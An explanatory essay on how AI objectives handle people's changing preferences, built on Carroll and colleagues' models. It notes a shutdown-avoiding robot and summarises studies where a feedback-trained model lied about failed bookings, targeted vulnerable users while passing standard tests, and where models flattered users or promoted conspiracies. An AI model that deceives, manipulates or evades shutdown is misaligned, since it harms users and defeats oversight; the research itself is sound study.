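Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately from the rest of the system. In his game, a robot that always obeys a shutdown order restores an average reward of 0.9, even with the sign error. It is hard, though, to stop the robot from avoiding the places where the order works. A large reward for shutting down makes healthy robots switch themselves off too. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would have received by continuing makes it indifferent, but then any tiny gain from avoiding the button, such as reusing its parts, is enough to make the robot avoid it. Carey wants a robot with no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it, under a wide range of programming mistakes. The TI-ignoring safeguard that Everitt and colleagues suggest for learning processes could leave the robot with no reason to remove the module, without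 assuming a fixed human value, but it gives the robot no reason to protect the module from accidents.

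## What each objective does when the person's preferences change

The agent in the career example didn't know what the person wanted and couldn't find out by asking again. In their 2024 work on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues set that difficulty aside by assuming the AI knows how a person would score every outcome, both now and after any change the AI might cause. Its designers still have to decide which of those scores it should act on.

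### A decision process in which the person changes too

Carroll and colleagues call their model a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. It has states, actions and transition probabilities like an ordinary decision process, and it adds the person's *cognitive state*, θ. This covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together:

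T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which can score any step, even one that happens while the person is in a different state. The model can therefore represent what someone thinks today about being happily manipulated next year.

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. If one is, the AI can follow it however much the person changes.

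In the paper's main example of ambiguity, an AI can turn a person named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the AI either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the "influenced" state, or does nothing, which returns him to his "natural" state.

| Bob's cognitive state | Score for showing him conspiracy theories | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

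By Bob's natural preferences, the AI should never show him this material, even if he has come to like it. By his influenced preferences, it should always do so, even if he has stopped wanting it. Suppose he starts in his natural state and the AI plans three steps ahead:

| What the AI does | Score by Bob's preferences at each moment | Score by his initial preferences | Score by his final preferences |
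|---|---|---|---|
| Shows him conspiracy theories every time | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | −300 | 300 |
| Does nothing | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 30 | 30 |

Scoring by the preferences of the moment favours making Bob a conspiracy theorist, because his enthusiasm over two steps outweighs his disgust in one. If there were only two steps, showing him the material would total 0 and doing nothing would total 20, so the AI would leave him alone. Scoring by his final preferences favours influence even with a single step, because it uses the preferences Bob has after the AI has changed him.

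Both objectives resemble existing practice. A recommender system that learns from clicks uses each click as a sign of what the user prefers at that moment, while a chatbot that learns from ratings given after a conversation relies on users who have already heard everything it said.

Scoring each step by the person's preferences at that step can go against a preference that never changes. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person initially gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. After the AI has influenced them, they give 25 and 20. They prefer being left alone in both states, but leaving them alone for three steps scores 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI gains by keeping the person in a state where they give everything a higher score. Concluding that the person is happier in that state assumes that the 20 and the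 5 are on the same scale.

### Lock-in, and reading the preferences again

Scoring by initial preferences protects Bob only if he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, showing him more conspiracy content scores 300 over three steps and stopping scores −300, so the AI keeps him as he is. If he later loses interest and asks it to stop, it still scores his future by the preferences he started with, so it draws him back in. This effect is called *lock-in*, and Carroll and colleagues expect it from a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while the user still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. *Constructive Alignment* similarly warns that a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

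This objective differs from current-RF optimization, in which the agent rereads its reward function at every step. Carroll and colleagues work out that version separately in an appendix, but they cite Everitt and colleagues as an example of this objective, which makes the two easy to confuse.

For Bob, the two versions differ only if something other than the AI changes his preferences. If he happens to lose interest in conspiracy theories, an AI that rereads his preferences will stop showing them to him, while one with a fixed function will continue. Otherwise, both will keep showing them, because Bob will still want them whenever the first AI rereads his preferences. Retraining the AI on fresh feedback has the same weakness, since Bob will sincerely ask for more.

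A current-RF agent also gets its reward function from its own program, not directly from Bob's preferences. If nobody updates the program when Bob's preferences change, the agent behaves as if its reward function were fixed.

*Moral Change or Noise?* suggests reweighting feedback when someone's preferences have legitimately changed, and using noise-resistant methods when the variation is random. A developer couldn't use either technique to decide what to do about Bob. His new answers are steady, so they don't look like noise, and someone would have to decide whether the change was legitimate before reweighting his feedback.

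### Derek, who gets what he wanted

An AI that serves someone's initial preferences can also change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If it does, he will dislike living as a poet.

The best policy by Derek's initial preferences is to get him writing and keep encouraging him throughout the plan. He would then score his life at −10 per step by his preferences at the time. Carroll and colleagues point out that lowering this score, however far, wouldn't change the AI's choice, because the scores Derek gives after his preferences change don't count.

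Derek's case counts against the idea that an AI that ignores future preferences has no reason to change them. His unhappiness is only a side effect of the poetry, but every plan that is best by his initial preferences makes him unhappy.

Having the AI check Derek's preferences again at each step helps a little, because it stops encouraging him once he dislikes being a poet. But in Carroll and colleagues' model, his old ambition returns once the AI leaves him alone, so the AI starts encouraging him again. Derek alternates between wanting to be a poet and wanting to quit, and the AI helps him each time.

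### Eight objectives and five people

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | How it scores each step |
|---|---|
| Real-time | by the person's preferences at that step |
| Final | by their preferences at the end |
| Initial | by their preferences at the start |
| Natural-shift | by the preferences they would have had at that step if the AI had done nothing |
| Constrained real-time | by their preferences at that step, but the AI may use only policies that leave those preferences to develop as they would have without it |
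| Myopic | by their preferences at that step, ignoring everything later |
| Privileged | by one cognitive state that the designer has chosen |
| ParetoUD | by every reachable reward function separately, compared with doing nothing |

They test these objectives on the cases of Bob and Derek and on three others. In the first, a recommender can offer a user news or clickbait. A trusting user gets more out of clickbait at first, but becomes disillusioned and then gets less out of everything. In the second, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. In the third, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. The AI can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three or four, and he always drinks one unit less than he aims for.

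The next table shows what the AI does if Bob starts in his natural state, Derek is ambitious, the user is trusting, Diana is tired and the AI plans at least three steps ahead. For the recommender, offering news counts as doing nothing.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Recommender | Diana | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | shows conspiracy theories | nothing | news, with clickbait at the last step | nudges | nothing |
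| Final | shows conspiracy theories | encourages until the last step | news | nudges | nothing |
| Initial | nothing | encourages | clickbait | nothing | raises his target to three |
| Natural-shift | nothing | encourages | clickbait | nothing | raises his target to three |
| Constrained real-time | nothing | nothing | news | nothing | nothing |
| Myopic | nothing | encourages | clickbait | nothing | raises his target to four |
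| ParetoUD | nothing | nothing | news | nothing | raises his target to three |

The privileged objective has no row in the table because the AI's behaviour depends on which state the designer picks. Carroll and colleagues judge it wrong to show Bob conspiracy theories, to encourage Derek or to serve clickbait. To avoid all three, a designer would have to use Bob's preferences from before any influence but Derek's and the clickbait user's from afterwards, so no simple rule about choosing early or late preferences would work.

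Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that readers may disagree with these judgements. Derek's case seems the most open to dispute. He wanted to be a poet knowing it might not make him happy, and someone who thinks a life can be worthwhile without being pleasant might want the AI to encourage him.

The final objective leads to odd behavior toward Derek. The AI encourages him until the last step and then leaves him alone. His ambition returns in time to be the standard for judging the result, and by that standard his time as a poet was a success.

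The natural-shift objective does no better than the initial one in this table, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI and the user would have kept their trust. The two objectives differ if Bob starts out influenced. Left alone, he would return to his natural state after one step, so the natural-shift objective scores the first step by his influenced preferences and the others by his natural ones. Over three steps, the best plan is to show him conspiracy theories once and then stop, for a score of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. But an AI that makes a new plan at every step never stops, because Bob is still influenced each time and each new plan begins by showing him another conspiracy theory.

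The constrained objective avoids all the behaviour that Carroll and colleagues call wrong, but only because it leads the AI to do nothing in every example. They say it may be too conservative to be practical.

### How far ahead the AI looks

Researchers have disagreed about whether AI systems would influence people less if they planned over shorter periods. Carroll and colleagues show that the answer depends on the kind of influence. Bob is safe from a real-time objective that looks one or two steps ahead, because influencing him isn't worthwhile under that objective until the third step. The recommender's users are safer when the AI plans further ahead, since an AI that looks only one step ahead never takes into account the loss of their trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods.

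They also prove a more general result about the real-time objective. Suppose a person has two possible reward functions, the effects of the AI's actions are certain, and the person can't return to the first reward function once the AI has changed it. If some policy would get more reward per step in the long run after the change than any policy could without it, the AI will make the change whenever it plans far enough ahead, because the later gains will outweigh any reward lost at first. Without those restrictions, planning further ahead doesn't always favor influence. In one of their constructed examples, influencing the person is optimal if the AI plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead, but not if it plans fewer or more steps ahead.

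A developer may also be mistaken about how far ahead a system looks. Suppose a recommender picks each video to maximise its prediction of how long the user will keep watching in that session. It considers only one choice at a time. But if the developer keeps retraining the predictor on what happened after the system's own choices, and the predictions are accurate, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans the whole session.

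### Requiring every version of the person to agree

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own cautious proposal. It first keeps only the policies that are *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that by every reachable reward function they do at least as well as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ,

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π by R_θ. Among these policies, it picks one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other policy in the set does better by one reward function without doing worse by another.

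A similar idea appears in the debate about when it is acceptable to nudge people. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off in their own judgement afterwards. The change in Bob's beliefs would pass that test, since he ends up pleased with them. Richard Pettigrew therefore suggested in 2022 that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's condition to an AI that acts many times and could change the person in many ways.

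ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor the cook would prefer the AI to have encouraged cooking, and Taylor the teacher would prefer it to have encouraged teaching, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But staying stuck is the worst result by every reward function, so ParetoUD allows the AI to encourage either career. ParetoUD doesn't have to compare the cook's scores with the teacher's, so the scores need not be on the same scale.

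Bob and Diana get no such help. Every time the AI shows Bob a conspiracy theory, it loses 110 points by his natural preferences compared with doing nothing, so only inaction passes. Inaction always passes because it is the baseline for comparison. When nothing else passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether to build the system at all.

The test may also become stricter as AI becomes more capable. It counts every cognitive state the AI could bring about, including those it does not intend to cause. An AI that is better at changing people can bring about more of these states, and a single state in which the person has unusual preferences is enough to rule out a policy they would welcome in all the others.

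Charlie's case shows that the test can also be too lenient. By each of his reward functions, drinking two units is better than drinking one, so ParetoUD allows the AI to frighten him into aiming for three. He then scores two units at −5, whereas he would have scored them at 0 with his original target. The difference includes a penalty for his anxiety, which depends on his reward function rather than on how much he drinks. When the test compares two policies by the same reward function, that penalty appears on both sides and cancels out, so the test does not account for the anxiety the AI caused.

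### Two people with the same numbers

Diana's case has the same scores as Bob's, with a nudge in place of the conspiracy theories and tiredness in place of his natural state. Any rule that uses only the structure and the scores must therefore treat the two cases alike, even if nudging Diana is right and influencing Bob is wrong.

A designer who knew about both cases could write a special rule for each. That won't work for a social media feed or a general assistant, which influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics in more ways than anyone could list.

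Carroll and colleagues accept that a more detailed model could separate the two cases but doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice. They think real people could easily give the same scores in two cases that call for opposite treatment.

The argument also assumes that the AI ought to nudge Diana, and Carroll and colleagues aren't sure it should. They consider leaving her alone more or less acceptable, but find nudging her hard to judge because it may be paternalistic. On that view, an AI that did nothing in both cases would make no clear mistake. So the argument is strongest against designers who want their AI to improve people. Identical numbers are much less of a problem for designers who would settle for an AI that leaves people as it finds them.

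### Are the numbers fair?

These examples depend on scores that Carroll and colleagues made up. If Bob's natural self had scored the conspiracy theories at −300, the real-time objective would have left him alone for three steps. They reply that they chose numbers a developer might plausibly get by asking people. Someone who despises conspiracy theories could well say that an AI shouldn't show him any, especially if he had started to believe them.

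People who favour the real-time objective could accept the numbers and argue that if Bob's enthusiasm really is worth 100 per step, perhaps he is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that this adds up one person's scores across different times and cognitive states, as if a point always meant the same thing. Philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense. Even if the comparisons do make sense, a developer would need to measure both sets of scores accurately enough to rely on the total.

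Another possible reply is that if Bob truly objects, his objection should grow with the length of the plan. If he gives −x to the first exposure and the AI plans H steps ahead, influence stops paying when

−x + 100(H − 1) < 10H, or x > 90H − 100.

Bob would need to make x more than 170 for three steps and more than 8,900 for a hundred. But then he would be choosing his scores to get the result he wants. His influenced self could do the same by raising the 100, his natural self could respond, and the scores would grow without end and no longer measure how much either version of Bob cares. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

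### Exploiting users in simulation

Experiments since 2024 have tested whether AI systems exploit the people who rate them, and whether talking to an AI changes people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the model's behavior was almost entirely acceptable at first.

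The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. It learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal and who gave higher ratings for support. In a set-up closer to Bob's case, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did had a good experience at first and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.

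Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave harmful advice only to them. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training. A developer who looked at average behaviour would probably have missed the problem.

The attempted remedies had mixed results. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lying but taught the model to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

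All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Most of the users also had their weaknesses from the start, so the experiment is better evidence about exploiting people than about changing what they want. Its most useful finding for the choice of objective is that one or two turns were enough, so keeping an AI's planning short doesn't stop it from learning to exploit users who reward it immediately.

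### Changing real people's minds

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time.

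They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. Some talked to a flattering model and others to one that didn't automatically take their side. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right" and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants read a flattering reply about an imaginary conflict. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference to either measure.

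People also trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, same title), participants rated its responses 9 per cent higher in quality. A system that learns from such ratings will therefore learn to flatter, even if no one intends it to influence how people see their conflicts. But Cheng and colleagues compared one AI with another, so their results don't show how people would have judged themselves without any AI. They also measured only what people intended to do, and only straight after the conversation.

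Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came close to testing Bob's case in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked to an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against the theory. In the first three experiments, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

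| Version of GPT-4o | Average change when it argued for the theory | Average change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The researchers told the AI to influence people in these experiments, so the results show that it can, not that it has an incentive to. The participants' ratings suggest that rewarding an AI for high ratings could create that incentive, because people rated it higher when it promoted the conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, they gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it promoted the theory and 3.84 when it argued against it. They also found it more collaborative and more informative when it promoted the theory.

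The participants were easier to change back than Bob, whose influenced self gives −100 to being left alone. After the experiment, the AI explained to those it had misled what it had done and corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant was 49 per cent confident that the government controls behaviour with aircraft trails, 99 per cent confident after talking to the standard model, and 10 per cent confident after the correction. But all this happened in one sitting, and the correction came from the same AI that had just persuaded them. People who have believed something for years, among others who agree, may be much harder to persuade.

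Telling the AI to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and almost no less effective at arguing against them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, refused nearly every request to promote one. These safeguards restrict how an AI may influence people, so they treat Bob and Diana differently without anyone having to decide whose preferences should count. A trainer could still nudge Diana off the couch using only accurate statements. But the safeguards don't protect Bob completely, since belief still rose by 4.6 points when the AI was told to be accurate, and only 5.9 per cent of its claims for the conspiracy theories were clearly false.
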